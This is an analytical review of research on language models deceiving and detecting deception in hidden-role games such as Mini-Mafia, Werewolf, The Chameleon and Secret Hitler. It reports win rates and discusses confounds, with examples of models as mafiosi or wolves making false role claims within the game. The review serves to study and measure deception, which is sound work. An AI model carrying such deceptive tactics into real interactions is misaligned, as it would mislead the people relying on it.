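Players can also copy each other's suspicions. Suppose that in Carrot-Parsnip a randomly chosen player accuses a random other player first, and everyone follows. The accuser is a Carrot 80% of the time and then has a one in four chance of being right, so the group finds the Parsnip in 20% of games, which is the chance baseline. But if Parsnips never accuse first, the first accuser is always a Carrot, and the group reaches 25% without judging anyone's behaviour.

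GPT-4o mini removed the Parsnip in 27.5% of its 229 eliminations, too small a sample to distinguish this rate from 25%. Its small edge could therefore come from cautious Parsnips and obedient Carrots. However, in Bicuspid Valve's reading of the transcripts, Parsnips accuse too readily, which would push an obedient group's score below 20%.

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far models follow accusations. They recorded 200 seven-player games of Werewolf between language models and had Claude Opus 4.6 mark 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of these messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

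The tested model then took the place of a surviving player on the village side. It read everything that player had seen and rated both the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then read the accusation and its own earlier ratings, and reported how far each opinion had shifted, again from −3 to +3. Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 120 billion parameters. They also ran a preliminary test on six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

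The models could tell wolves from villagers to some extent before they read the accusation. The gap between their average ratings of the two was 0.80 points for the smallest models, about 1.3 for those above 10 billion parameters, and 2.01 for the closed models. Reading the accusation then changed their ratings.

| Who made the accusation | Change in suspicion of the accused, open-weight models | Change in suspicion of the accused, closed models |
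|---|---|---|
| Villager whom the model trusted | +0.94 | +0.63 |
| Wolf whom the model trusted | +0.96 | +0.81 |
| Villager whom the model distrusted | +0.33 | −0.46 |
| Wolf whom the model distrusted | +0.14 | −0.62 |

Once a model trusted the accuser, it made little difference whether the accuser was a wolf or whether the accusation was true. When open-weight models trusted an accuser who was a wolf, their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.89 if the accused was also a wolf and by 0.97 if the accused was innocent. So a model that has misjudged one player is likely to misjudge anyone that player accuses. Closed models were much better than open-weight models at resisting accusers they already distrusted, but they still followed the ones they trusted.

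These results also complicate Bicuspid Valve's explanation that Parsnips get caught because accusing people looks suspicious. After direct accusations, the open-weight models became less suspicious of the accuser, whether the accuser was a villager (a shift of −0.51) or a wolf (−0.34). Only the closed models became more suspicious of wolves who accused someone (+0.50). However, a first-round accusation in Carrot-Parsnip may well look worse than one in Werewolf, because there is no evidence to base it on, while Werewolf players can use votes and deaths.

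Despite its title, the study can't fully separate the effect of who makes an accusation from the effect of what it says, because Yang and colleagues never gave the same message to two different speakers. Trusted players may have made better arguments or spoken when the evidence was stronger, and either would make trust seem to matter more than it does. Yang and colleagues note that showing the models their own earlier ratings may also have anchored their answers.

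### Players who want to look guilty

In a two-sided game, the most suspicious-looking player is usually the right one to vote out. A model can therefore win by following suspicious cues without considering why someone might produce them, which Mittal calls the cue-sufficiency problem. To separate looking suspicious from being the right player to vote out, Mittal added a Jester to Werewolf. The Jester wins only by getting voted out, so it tries to look guilty. With GPT-4.1 in every role, the Villagers won all 11 games without a Jester and 35% of games with one.

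Part of this drop comes from the game's rules. The group can recover from voting out an innocent Villager, but voting out the Jester ends the game at once. Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished games and name each player's role. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from picking one of the four roles at random. But the Jester is also a deceiver, since it wants the other players to think it is a Werewolf. The result therefore shows that DeepSeek-V3.1 couldn't tell which kind of deceiver the Jester was, and leaves open whether it could tell deceivers from honest players.

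### Controls that would separate the explanations

The all-Carrot experiment compared a deceptive outsider with an honest one. Repeating both versions with five copies of Grok would add a deceptive insider and an honest one. If the Groks still eliminated a Grok Parsnip far more often than any particular Grok Carrot, unfamiliar writing couldn't be the reason. The tournament included ten games of this kind, but the published totals don't separate them, and all 39 of Grok's wins could have come from the other 40 games.

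Another option is to have one model paraphrase every message before the players see it, which would remove most stylistic differences between models. If the score did not fall, that would be good evidence against the outsider explanation, but a lower score would be ambiguous because paraphrasing might also remove real signs of deception.

An experimenter could test whether Carrots recognise deception or only a habit that goes with it by giving the habit to an honest player. The experimenter would tell one Carrot to accuse somebody in the first round without lying about anything. This borrows the idea of the Jester, except that the Carrot would have nothing to hide. If the group eliminated this Carrot as often as a Parsnip who accused early, the group would be detecting early accusations rather than deception.

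Researchers can separate the detector's contribution (sᵢ) from the deceiver's (hⱼ) only if every model plays both roles against every other model and the result for each pairing is published. Each model should also play the lone honest outsider, as Haiku did, to show how often it attracts votes when innocent.

For accusations, the simplest control is to show different copies of a model the same message under different speakers' names. In live play, researchers could also ask each player privately, after every message, how much it suspects each of the others. This would show whether suspicion of the Parsnip rises after the Parsnip's own messages or only after somebody else accuses the Parsnip, in which case the players are following the accuser. Half of these questions should ask whether a player is honest and half whether the player is deceiving, because some models lean towards one answer.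 Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a particular tool was wise, and then reversed the question. Four of the 16 models tested this way had looked reluctant to act mainly because they preferred to answer "No".

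## Can a model tell which of two opposed speakers is lying?

In Carrot-Parsnip, four honest players who don't know each other's roles have to agree on whom to eliminate, so the result depends partly on how readily they follow each other. Mini-Mafia, a four-player version of Mafia, leaves the decision to one player, who usually hears two others accuse each other and must work out which one is lying. Costa and Vicente (2025) designed Mini-Mafia in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* to measure three abilities separately: deceiving, detecting deception, and getting others to believe a true report.

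### How one vote decides the game

The players are Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana. A program randomly makes one of them the mafioso, one the detective and two villagers. The detective is equivalent to the Seer in Werewolf. In Mini-Mafia, the mafioso always kills a villager at night, and the detective always investigates the mafioso. Nobody tells the models that these actions are fixed.

That leaves three players for the day. The detective knows who the mafioso is, and the surviving villager knows only their own role. In each of two rounds, the three speak in random order, with at most 200 characters per message. Then they all vote at once on whom to arrest, and the program breaks ties at random. The town (the detective and the villagers) wins if the mafioso is arrested.

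Suppose Alice is the mafioso, Bob the detective and Diana the villager, and Bob votes for Alice. If Diana does too, Alice has two votes and loses. If Diana votes for Bob, Alice will normally do the same, and Bob is voted out. If Alice votes for Diana instead, each player has one vote and the town still has a one in three chance of winning. So if the detective votes for the mafioso, the town always wins when the villager votes correctly and usually loses when she doesn't.

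Diana, the villager, would be right 50% of the time by guessing at random, because she knows she isn't the mafioso and has two other players to choose from. She has to accuse exactly one of them, so a general truth bias or lie bias can't change her score.

### Results for ten models

Costa and Vicente tested ten models, from Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 to three small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To measure detection, they varied which model played the villager while a single model played both the mafioso and the detective. The villager therefore couldn't identify the mafioso by a difference in writing style, as Grok may have done in Carrot-Parsnip.

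Five models took turns playing this pair, and each of the ten villagers played 100 games against each pair. The experiments on deceiving and on disclosing the truth had the same design, but each varied a different role. The three experiments used 150 combinations of models in total, but the five in which one model plays every role appear in all three, so there are 140 distinct combinations and 14,000 games.

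Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best villager, voting for the mafioso 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, no better than chance. The table shows how many games out of 100 the town won for four of the models that played the villager.

| Villager | GPT-5 Mini pair | Grok 3 Mini pair | GPT-4.1 Mini pair | DeepSeek V3.1 pair | Mistral 7B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
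| Grok 3 Mini | 98 | 92 | 82 | 76 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93 | 78 | 82 | 62 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87 | 75 | 73 | 70 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 44 | 54 | 62 | 42 |

Sonnet's town won 54.4% of these games, slightly more than its share of correct votes, probably because some wrong votes led to ties. The other six villagers won between 56% and 63%, so most of the models did only a little better than guessing.

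If a judge compares two speakers and accuses whichever seems more dishonest, being right 85.7% of the time corresponds to a sensitivity of

d′ = √2 × z(0.857) ≈ 1.5

That is far above Bond and DePaulo's human average of 0.24, but a player often claimed to have investigated the culprit, which gave Grok an advantage.

### A formula for who wins

A revised version of *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* proposes that three numbers, one for each player, predict the result:

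logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the probability that the mafia wins, and logit(p) is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's detection ability.

The formula follows from three assumptions:

1. The log-odds depend only on v and on the gap between the two speakers, x = m − d. We can write them as f(x, v).
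2. If the speakers are equally good, each side wins half the time, so f(0, v) = 0 for every v.
3. If v is zero, the villager is guessing and the gap makes no difference, so f(x, 0) = 0 for every x.

For small x and v, we can approximate any smooth function by its terms up to second order:

f(x, v) ≈ a + bx + cv + ex² + gxv + hv²

Under the second assumption, nothing may remain when x = 0, so a, c and h must be zero. The third assumption likewise requires b and e to be zero. Only gxv is left, and we can choose units for v so that g = 1.

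Suppose v = 2. If the mafioso is slightly better than the detective, with m − d = 0.5, the log-odds are 1 and the mafia wins 73% of the time. If the detective is better, with m − d = −0.8, the log-odds are −1.6 and the mafia wins 17% of the time. The values of m, d and v are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding 10 to every m and d leaves the win probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every m and d while halving every v.

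v measures how strongly the villager responds to the better speaker, so calling it "detection" is a bit misleading. When the mafioso is the better speaker, a higher v makes the villager wrong more often. In the first example, raising v from 2 to 4 raises the mafia's chances from 73% to 88%, while at v = 0 they would be 50%. A villager who could detect lies would help the town whichever speaker was better.

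In the raw results, even the best villager depended heavily on the detective. When Grok 3 Mini played both the villager and the mafioso, the town won 97 games out of 100 with Claude Opus 4.1 as the detective and 28 with Llama 3.1 8B. Grok looks like an excellent detector partly because most of the detectives it heard were more convincing than the mafiosi. As in Carrot-Parsnip, the win rate depends on all the players, but here there are three.

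### How well the formula fits

Costa and Vicente checked the formula by cross-validation, fitting it to four-fifths of the data and predicting the remaining fifth, five times over. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and result, where lower is better. The formula scored 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the baseline's 0.0312.

The revised paper calls the 0.0312 baseline random, but it is close to the score from always predicting the mafia's overall win rate of 35%. Predicting a 50% win rate for every combination would score about 0.052. The paper's baseline is therefore harder to beat, which makes the result more impressive.

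A score of 0.0073 means the predicted win rate is typically off by about 8.5 percentage points. Luck accounts for about 4.5 points in a run of 100 games, so some of the error comes from the formula itself. The formula is an approximation that is only good when the gap between the speakers is small, and the largest errors do occur where it predicts an easy mafia win.

When Mistral 7B played both the villager and the mafioso with Llama as the detective, for example, the town won 26 of 100 games. According to the formula, Mistral's results should stay fairly close to 50% whoever the detective is, because it won only 278 of its 500 games in the detection experiment, which suggests a low v. Llama may sometimes have failed to vote for the mafioso it had identified, in which case the villager's vote no longer decides the game.

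The formula also implies that all villagers lean towards the same speaker and differ only in how strongly. But against the Mistral pair, Grok's town won 70 games and Opus's won 43, when the formula puts both on the same side of 50. The 43 could be bad luck, but different villagers might also be persuaded by different things, which a single number v can't represent.

A larger gap in the evidence is that no experiment used three different models in the three roles. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* says that the formula can predict all 1,000 possible assignments of ten models to these roles, but 720 of those assignments use three different models.

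The rankings may also depend on the prompt. When a minimal prompt replaced the usual instructions of about 800 words, the deception scores correlated only moderately with the originals (0.5 ± 0.2). There was no such check for detection.

### Names and the last word

Players' names slightly affect how often they win, even though the program assigns them at random. Players called Bob won 55.96% of their games and players called Diana 53.76%, a difference of 2.2 ± 0.7 percentage points. Alice and Charlie fell in between. Costa and Vicente attribute the difference to some names attracting more trust. They also report a mild advantage for male names, but it is only 0.4 points and could easily be chance.

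Speaking order matters more. Detectives won 71.7% of the games in which they spoke last, 7.1 points above their overall rate of 64.6%. Mafiosi gained 6.0 points from speaking last, and villagers gained nothing. The town won 71.7% of games when the detective spoke last and 58.6% when the mafioso did, a 13-point difference that comes only from randomly shuffling the speaking order.

The obvious explanation for the last speaker's advantage is that nobody can answer the last message. But models don't always favour the last speaker. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weak ones took turns debating questions, and the strong model influenced the final majority answer more when it spoke first. No model in that debate was supposed to hide anything, so an early answer may have given the others a starting point, whereas in Mini-Mafia other players can answer an early accusation.

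Names and speaking orders are random, so their effects average out over many games and don't favour any model in the rankings. They matter much more in conclusions drawn from a few transcripts. Costa and Vicente use the game described next to illustrate name bias, but a single game can't show a bias of two percentage points.

### Claims that nobody contests

In that game, GPT-5 Mini plays both Bob, the mafioso, and Diana, the detective. Claude Sonnet 4 plays Alice, the villager. In her first message, Diana says she investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Bob calls this "suspiciously convenient" and asks why a detective would reveal herself so soon, but never claims to be the detective himself. Alice replies that Diana's claim is bold and asks why she chose Bob. In her last message, Alice says she is leaning towards believing Diana. She then votes to arrest Diana, and the mafia wins.

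The vote contradicts what Alice has just said, so Sonnet's mistake here may not have been one of judgement. Her question was also a poor test of honesty, because a detective has no information during the first night and even a real one can only answer that the choice was a guess.

Alice could have solved this game without considering how either player spoke. In Mini-Mafia, the detective always survives the night, so one of the other two players must be the detective. Diana says she is. If she were lying, Bob would be the real detective and would surely say so. He doesn't, so Diana is telling the truth.

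Alice can't be quite this certain, because nobody has announced the dead player's role and she doesn't know that the night is fixed. For all she knows, Charlie was the detective. In that case, Diana could be a mafioso who invented her investigation, and Bob could be an ordinary villager with no special role to claim.

We can estimate the probability that Diana is honest. If the mafioso chose a victim at random, Charlie was equally likely to be the detective or the other villager, given that Alice survived. A living detective who chose at random would have investigated the mafioso one time in three. Let f be the probability that a mafioso who had killed the detective would invent a finding like Diana's. If real mafiosi never respond by claiming to be the detective, the odds that Diana is honest are 1/3 to f. With f = 1/10, the probability that she is honest is 77%.

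In practice f should be small, because the mafioso doesn't know the victim's role either and so risks being contradicted by the real detective if he falsely claims to be one. An uncontested claim is therefore good evidence even under the rules Alice was given, but that evidence comes only from roles and incentives, not from conversational cues.

This could account for much of a good score. Imagine a villager who can't detect lies at all but always believes a player who claims to be the detective, unless the other player claims it too. If both of them claim it, or neither does, the villager tosses a coin. Provided that a lone claim always comes from the real detective, this villager would match Grok's 85.7% if 29% of games had two claims or none:

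0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86

We therefore need to know how often mafiosi make a rival claim, but neither version of the paper reports it. The first version prints six games. In two of them the mafioso claims to be the detective, in three the detective's claim goes uncontested, and in one nobody claims the role. We can't use these games to estimate how common rival claims are, because Costa and Vicente chose several of them for their entertainment value, and the mafia won five of the six, compared with 35% of games overall.

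DeepSeek V3.1 played the mafioso in both games with a rival claim, and won both. In one, it waited until the last message of the game to claim to be the real detective, when the actual detective, played by Claude Opus 4.1, could no longer reply. In the other, the mafioso, Alice, said that she had investigated Diana and found her to be a villager. Diana knew she was a villager, so she took this as confirmation of Alice's claim, but it was no evidence that Alice had investigated anyone. Alice could have worked out Diana's role, because Bob had just correctly named Alice as the mafioso. He was therefore almost certainly the detective, which left Diana as the villager.

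Epicmafia Wiki's *Counter claim*, a guide for human players of an online version of the game, calls rival claims to town roles essential for the mafia's side. Models make such claims in longer games too. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a game of Werewolf in which the real Seer exposed a wolf played by Grok 4. The wolf replied that he was the actual Seer and had found his accuser to be a werewolf. The one remaining villager believed him and voted out the Seer. According to Foaster, the tactic turns a certain loss into an even chance.

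Models don't always believe uncontested claims. In the two other games where a claim went unchallenged, the villager also voted for the detective. In a longer test game with eight discussion rounds, a DeepSeek villager rejected the detective's claim because it came too late, whereas Sonnet had complained that Diana's came too early. Agarwal and colleagues measured a similar effect in Werewolf, where the other players' suspicion of the Seer fell only from 57.2% to 48.5% after the Seer revealed what it knew. Sonnet may even have scored at chance level because it believed some good claims and rejected others for bad reasons.

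The differences between the pairs fit the idea that role logic helps the better villagers. Grok, Opus and DeepSeek all did best against the GPT-5 Mini pair, whose mafioso made no rival claim in the game above. They did clearly worse against the DeepSeek pair and worst against the Mistral pair. Mistral was playing the detective in the game where nobody claimed to be the detective. But the pairs differ in many other ways, and a few printed games can't show what each model usually does.

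The code and data are public, so anyone could sort the games by whether the mafioso claimed to be the detective and score the villagers separately for each group. If Grok stayed far above 50% in games where two players claimed to be the detective, it would have to be using something in what they said or how they said it. If it fell to about 50%, its lead over the other models would come from following the logic of the game.

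## What happens when the game also requires planning?

A Mini-Mafia villager can often work out who is lying from the rules alone. Longer games also require planning, which could make deceivers easier or harder to find, depending on who has to plan. A deceiver who plans badly leaves evidence unrelated to how they talk. An honest player who plans well may have good reasons to hide something, and so may look like a deceiver.

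### A plan that GPT-4o mini missed

Before Carrot-Parsnip, Bicuspid Valve designed a game called Apple-Banana. Four of its five players are Apples and one is the Banana, and only the Banana knows who the Banana is. In the third of six rounds, the players vote to eliminate someone, under the same rules as in Carrot-Parsnip. In each of the other five rounds, everyone votes "Apple" or "Banana". The Apples score a point if everyone votes "Apple", and otherwise the Banana scores. The first side to reach three points wins.

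One Banana vote is therefore a veto. If the Banana survives round 3, it can veto rounds 4, 5 and 6 and collect the three points it needs. If it is eliminated in round 3, it has at most two points, and the remaining Apples can win the last three rounds. The first two rounds never decide the game, so the Banana gains nothing by voting Banana in them and risks drawing attention to itself. Its best plan is to vote Apple twice, survive the elimination vote while 2–0 down, then veto the last three rounds to win 3–2.

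GPT-4o mini almost never followed this plan. As the Banana, it nearly always voted Banana in round 1, round 2 or both, and the other players eliminated it. Telling it to think carefully about its long-term strategy hardly helped. Telling it that surviving the elimination vote guarantees a win helped somewhat, but the model still often voted Banana too early. Sometimes it announced that it might "misclick" and vote Banana in the next round, and the other players eliminated it for saying so.

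Bananas that survived round 3 often lost anyway. They reasoned that the others suspected them, so they should vote Apple to blend in, even though no elimination votes remained and the Apples needed only one more point. Some Apples also made the mistake of voting Banana early on to "uncover the real Banana", which could not work.

Bicuspid Valve kept adjusting the prompts and reports no win rates, so this is a description of common mistakes, not a measurement. The post concludes that cheap models can blend in fairly well when they have nothing else to do, but play very badly once they also have to plan.

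This also affects what the game measures. Apples who eliminate a Banana because of its early vote are relying on the voting record, not the conversation. If the Banana plays well, nobody votes Banana before round 3, so the votes carry no information and the Apples have to rely on talk, as in Carrot-Parsnip. Apple-Banana therefore tests detection from conversation only when the deceiver can plan. With GPT-4o mini as the Banana, a high score for the Apples would mostly show that they can use the voting record.

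Stronger models would probably find a plan this short, but longer games can still confuse them. Bicuspid Valve ran one game of Secret Hitler, described below, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One player wrongly decided that the game was over, gave away crucial information and immediately lost.

### Finding the chameleon and losing anyway

In The Chameleon, detection and strategy can be scored separately. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tests language models on the game in groups of four. All four players see the same list of 16 words, but only three know which one is the secret word. The fourth is the chameleon. Each player gives a one-word clue, in random order, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, if caught, by guessing the secret word in one try. The other three therefore need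 to recognise each other's clues without giving the word away.

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games for each of six models playing against copies of itself.

| Model in all four seats | Group identified the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Non-chameleons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
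| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

Random guessing would identify the chameleon 25% of the time, so GPT-5 was far above chance. It still lost every game, because the chameleon guessed the word in all 64 games in which the group caught it. Ranking these models by wins would almost reverse their order by detection. Qwen3 32B, for example, was the worst at finding the chameleon but won the most games.

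The non-chameleons could have done much better by ignoring the secret word altogether. Suppose they agree in advance to give the same meaningless clue whatever the word is, and then to vote for whoever spoke first. With N players in random order, the first speaker is the chameleon with probability 1/N. The clues have told the chameleon nothing, so with K words on the list it guesses wrongly with probability (K − 1)/K. The non-chameleons win if both things happen:

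P(win) = (1/N) × (K − 1)/K = (K − 1)/NK

With K = 16 and N = 4, this is 15/64, or 23%.

The comparison is a little unfair because the models had no chance to agree on anything beforehand. But they would hardly have needed to agree on the vote, only to give clues that revealed nothing. If the three non-chameleons each voted at random for another player, they would still pick the chameleon about a quarter of the time, because the rules break ties so that somebody is always chosen.

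An even better strategy is for each player to name a shorter list of words that still includes the secret one. With 15 words, the first speaker could name 12, the second 9 of those 12, the third 6 and the last 3. A chameleon has to cut the list without knowing which word to keep, and if it cuts the secret word, the others know at once who it is. The chameleon then knows only that the secret is one of the three words it removed. Karabag and colleagues prove that this strategy wins at least about a third of games with these numbers. It requires players to plan for what each clue will tell the chameleon at the end, which the models failed to do. When Karabag and colleagues showed a GPT-4.1 chameleon only the first non-chameleon's clue, it guessed the word about 85% of the time.

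GPT-5's careless clues probably contributed to its 64% detection rate, because the chameleon stands out when the other three players all but name the word. The rate measures how well GPT-5 finds a chameleon when its own side is giving the secret away, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is an excellent detector held back by poor strategy. Karabag and colleagues tested more secretive play by adjusting Llama's internal activations while it wrote its clues. Caught chameleons then guessed the word 48% of the time, down from 86%, but the group also caught the chameleon less often, in 21% of games instead of 44%. With Qwen, the same method made the word harder to guess without lowering detection, so the trade-off may not be inevitable.

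It also provides little evidence about manner of speech. Suppose the category is sports, the secret word is "rugby", and the clues are "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "racket". A detector can spot the odd clue by knowing about rugby, without knowing anything about liars. The player who offered "racket" may have said nothing false, and an honest player with a strange idea of rugby would look just as guilty. Hidden-word games such as The Chameleon, Undercover and Spyfall test whether a detector can notice that someone's meaning doesn't fit. This is a very specific conversational cue, and it doesn't apply to a Parsnip, because there is no secret word for a Parsnip not to know.

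The published rules of The Chameleon include a discussion before the vote, which Karabag et al. left out. He et al. kept it and found that players could now lose by giving away the secret word as they talked. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o never used the word as a clue, but they named it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, a player defended the group by saying that "scrum, tackle, ruck and lineout all point to rugby". Caught chameleons guessed the word in 63% of games in which someone had named it, compared with 15% otherwise.

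Here the players gave the secret away by explaining their suspicions well. In Carrot-Parsnip, a Carrot can explain its reasoning fully without giving the Parsnip a second chance. The players may have revealed too much partly because the prompt did not warn them that the chameleon would read what they wrote.

### Honest players with something to hide

In Werewolf, some honest players also need to conceal things. A Seer who announces a discovery on the first day will probably die that night, so a sensible Seer often waits. Detectors therefore can't rely on concealment as a clue, as they can in Carrot-Parsnip, where only the Parsnip has anything to hide.

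Agarwal and colleagues had speakers in Werewolf label their own statements. They also had every other player judge whether each statement was deceptive and give a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Each listener's running suspicion of a player weighted the latest statement at 70% and everything earlier at 30%.

The headline result is that listeners judged 52% of statements correctly. That sounds like coin-tossing, but the baseline isn't 50%, and the figure doesn't match the paper's own counts:

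| | Listener judged it deceptive | Listener judged it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker called it deceptive | 702 | 526 |
| Speaker called it honest | 213 | 270 |

These counts give 972 correct judgements out of 1,711, or 57%. A listener who called everything deceptive would have scored 72%, because speakers labelled most of their own statements that way. The hit rate is 702/1,228 = 57% and the false-alarm rate is 213/483 = 44%, so

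d′ = z(0.57) − z(0.44) ≈ 0.33

This is slightly above Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24 for people judging strangers. The suspicion scores lead to much the same conclusion. A randomly chosen deceptive statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one between 55% and 58% of the time, depending on the role, compared with 50% for guessing.

The abstract's totals, given earlier, don't match those in the body of the paper, and the body's own figures are inconsistent. It reports 100 games and 324 statements, but its average of 32.4 statements per game implies ten games. The text gives the share of deceptive statements as 69%, but the counts by role add up to 73%, and a separate breakdown by type of deception covers 710 statements, 40% of them deceptive.

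We therefore can't determine from the paper how often these models deceived. The counts by role are consistent with the listeners' judgements, though, since 1,711 judgements of 324 statements means about five listeners per statement. These figures support the finding that listeners could barely tell deceptive statements from honest ones. But that finding depends on the speakers' own labels, and if models label their statements badly, no listener could agree with those labels reliably.

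The Seer and the Doctor, the two most useful players on the honest side, looked more suspicious than the Werewolves did. Average suspicion was 48% for Villagers, 53% for Werewolves, 55% for the Seer and 61% for the Doctor. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to withholding information. The Seer delays sharing its findings, and the Doctor can rarely prove that it has protected anyone. Suspicion of the Seer fell after it revealed what it knew. Suspicion of the Doctor was 62% after a failed protection and 54% after a successful one.

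The Seer's result is more reliable than the Doctor's. For the Doctor, the paper describes suspicion as steady at 44–46% over the rounds, which is inconsistent with an average of 61%.

The breakdown by type of deception also suggests that withholding attracts suspicion. Statements that speakers labelled as omissions received an average suspicion of 62%, compared with 57% for honest statements and 52% for fabrications. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that listeners miss omissions and catch fabrications, but their figures suggest the opposite. If the figures are right, these listeners were reacting to reticence. Suspecting reticent speakers would work tolerably well in a game where only deceivers withhold information, but badly in one where the Seer must also withhold it.

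### Secret Hitler

Secret Hitler requires more planning. A five-player game has three Liberals, one Fascist and Hitler, and the Fascist and Hitler know each other's roles. In each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to the chancellor, who enacts one of them. The Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The Fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three fascist policies are in place.

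A chancellor who enacts a fascist policy can always claim that the president handed over two fascist cards. The claim may be true, so the other players have to weigh it against the cards left in the deck, the president's account and how both have voted.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) asked models playing as Liberals to name every other player's role after each round. They could answer "unknown", but this counted as wrong.

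| Model | All players | The Fascist | Liberals | Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill 70B | 44% | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 46% | 47% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 53% | 30% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 22% | 17% | 1% |
| *Roles assigned at random* | 38% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| *Always "Liberal"* | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Bauer compares the models with a baseline that assigns roles at random in their actual proportions. A Liberal faces two Liberals, one Fascist and Hitler, so this baseline is right (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 37.5% of the time. Only R1 Distill and Qwen, both trained to reason at length before answering, beat this baseline. But no model reached the 50% that a player would get by always answering "Liberal".

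The models may still have learned something. R1 Distill named the Fascist correctly 61% of the time, far more often than random assignment would. Whether this shows skill depends on how often it also called Liberals Fascists. It failed to recognise Liberals 60% of the time. If most of those answers were "unknown", it was good at picking out the Fascist, but if most were "Fascist", it had little or no ability to tell the two roles apart. Gemma 3 12B was right less often than chance about every role, so its low score could also come mostly from answering "unknown".

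The conversation in these games was also rather artificial. The other four players were simple programs that chose their moves from a running score of each player's reputation, while a language model wrote their messages. A message could therefore be persuasive but unrelated to the program's reasons for its moves. Much of the useful evidence was probably in the policies and votes, which accumulate over the game. Accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off, at around 40% for most models and 50% for the best.

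Bauer also tried giving Llama 3.3 70B various kinds of help. It identified 43.1% of roles with no help, 41.2% with excerpts from a strategy guide for human players, and 38.8% with a memory of its earlier thoughts.

Playing well may not require detecting deception. Bauer put models into the final rounds of games between experienced humans and compared the models' votes with the humans'. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human 60–62% of the time, while random votes agreed 54% of the time. A simple bot agreed 85–87% of the time, even though, when playing a Liberal, it votes yes to every government without trying to detect deception. A model that votes like the experts might therefore just be approving every government. Bauer and colleagues have since built another benchmark, ParliamentBench, on the same framework.

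### Changing the planning and nothing else

Comparing these results with those from Carrot-Parsnip can't show whether planning makes models worse at detecting deception, because the studies differ in other ways that could lower scores. In Carrot-Parsnip, a group of five eliminates one player. In Werewolf, Agarwal and colleagues scored individual statements against the speakers' own labels, and in Secret Hitler, Bauer scored named roles and counted "unknown" as a mistake. Werewolf and Secret Hitler also differ from Carrot-Parsnip in the number of players and deceivers, have much longer rules and transcripts, and were played by different models.

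He et al. came closer to a fair comparison, because the same ten models played all six hidden-role games under one tournament format. Nine of the ten failed to beat chance reliably in at least one game. But the games still differed in what could expose the hidden player, so the results can't isolate the effect of planning either.

One experiment, *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did change the difficulty of the surrounding task while keeping the vote the same. It placed models in a grid of rooms, where crewmates had to complete tasks while hidden impostors sabotaged them. The players never spoke, so crewmates could base their votes only on what they had seen. When the number of rooms rose from 4 to 16, the models' score for completing tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Their voting accuracy stayed at about 33%, which is what guessing would give with two impostors among six other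 players.

Shindo and colleagues conclude that difficulty with navigation isn't what stops models from finding impostors. This is reasonable, since votes were no more accurate on the smallest map. In the main matches, votes were right only 30% of the time even though every player had a program that suggested the best route. But the experiment can't rule out that planning harms detection, because votes that are already no better than guesses can't get much worse. Finding a route also isn't strategic planning in the sense used here, since walls don't react to what a player does.

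A better experiment could use Apple-Banana, because its elimination vote is identical to Carrot-Parsnip's. Every version would have the same models in the same seats, five players, one deceiver and fifteen messages before the elimination vote. In the versions with Apple and Banana votes, one of the three discussion rounds would come before each of the first three votes. Only the handling of these votes would change:

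| Version | Who casts the Apple and Banana votes | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Talk only | nobody, because there are none | |
| Scripted votes | a program, for everyone | longer rules |
| Scripted Banana | the Apples themselves, and a program for the Banana | planning by the detectors |
| Free votes | all the players themselves | planning by the deceiver |

In the "scripted Banana" version, the program would always follow the best plan, so the Banana could never expose itself with an early vote. Only the Banana should know about the program, because if the Apples knew, any early Banana vote would prove that the player who cast it was honest.

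The main score would be how often the group eliminates the Banana in round 3, rather than who wins the game, so a Banana that survives but then loses its lead through poor play would still count as a successful deceiver. Each Apple should also privately name a suspect just before the vote, to separate poor detection from a failure to agree. Every version would then have the same baselines as Carrot-Parsnip, 20% for the group and 25% for a single Apple. Some games would have five honest players, to measure the false-alarm rate.

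The detectors would need to be clearly above chance in the talk-only version, or the experiment would have the same problem as the grid of rooms. Each version would also need about 360 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

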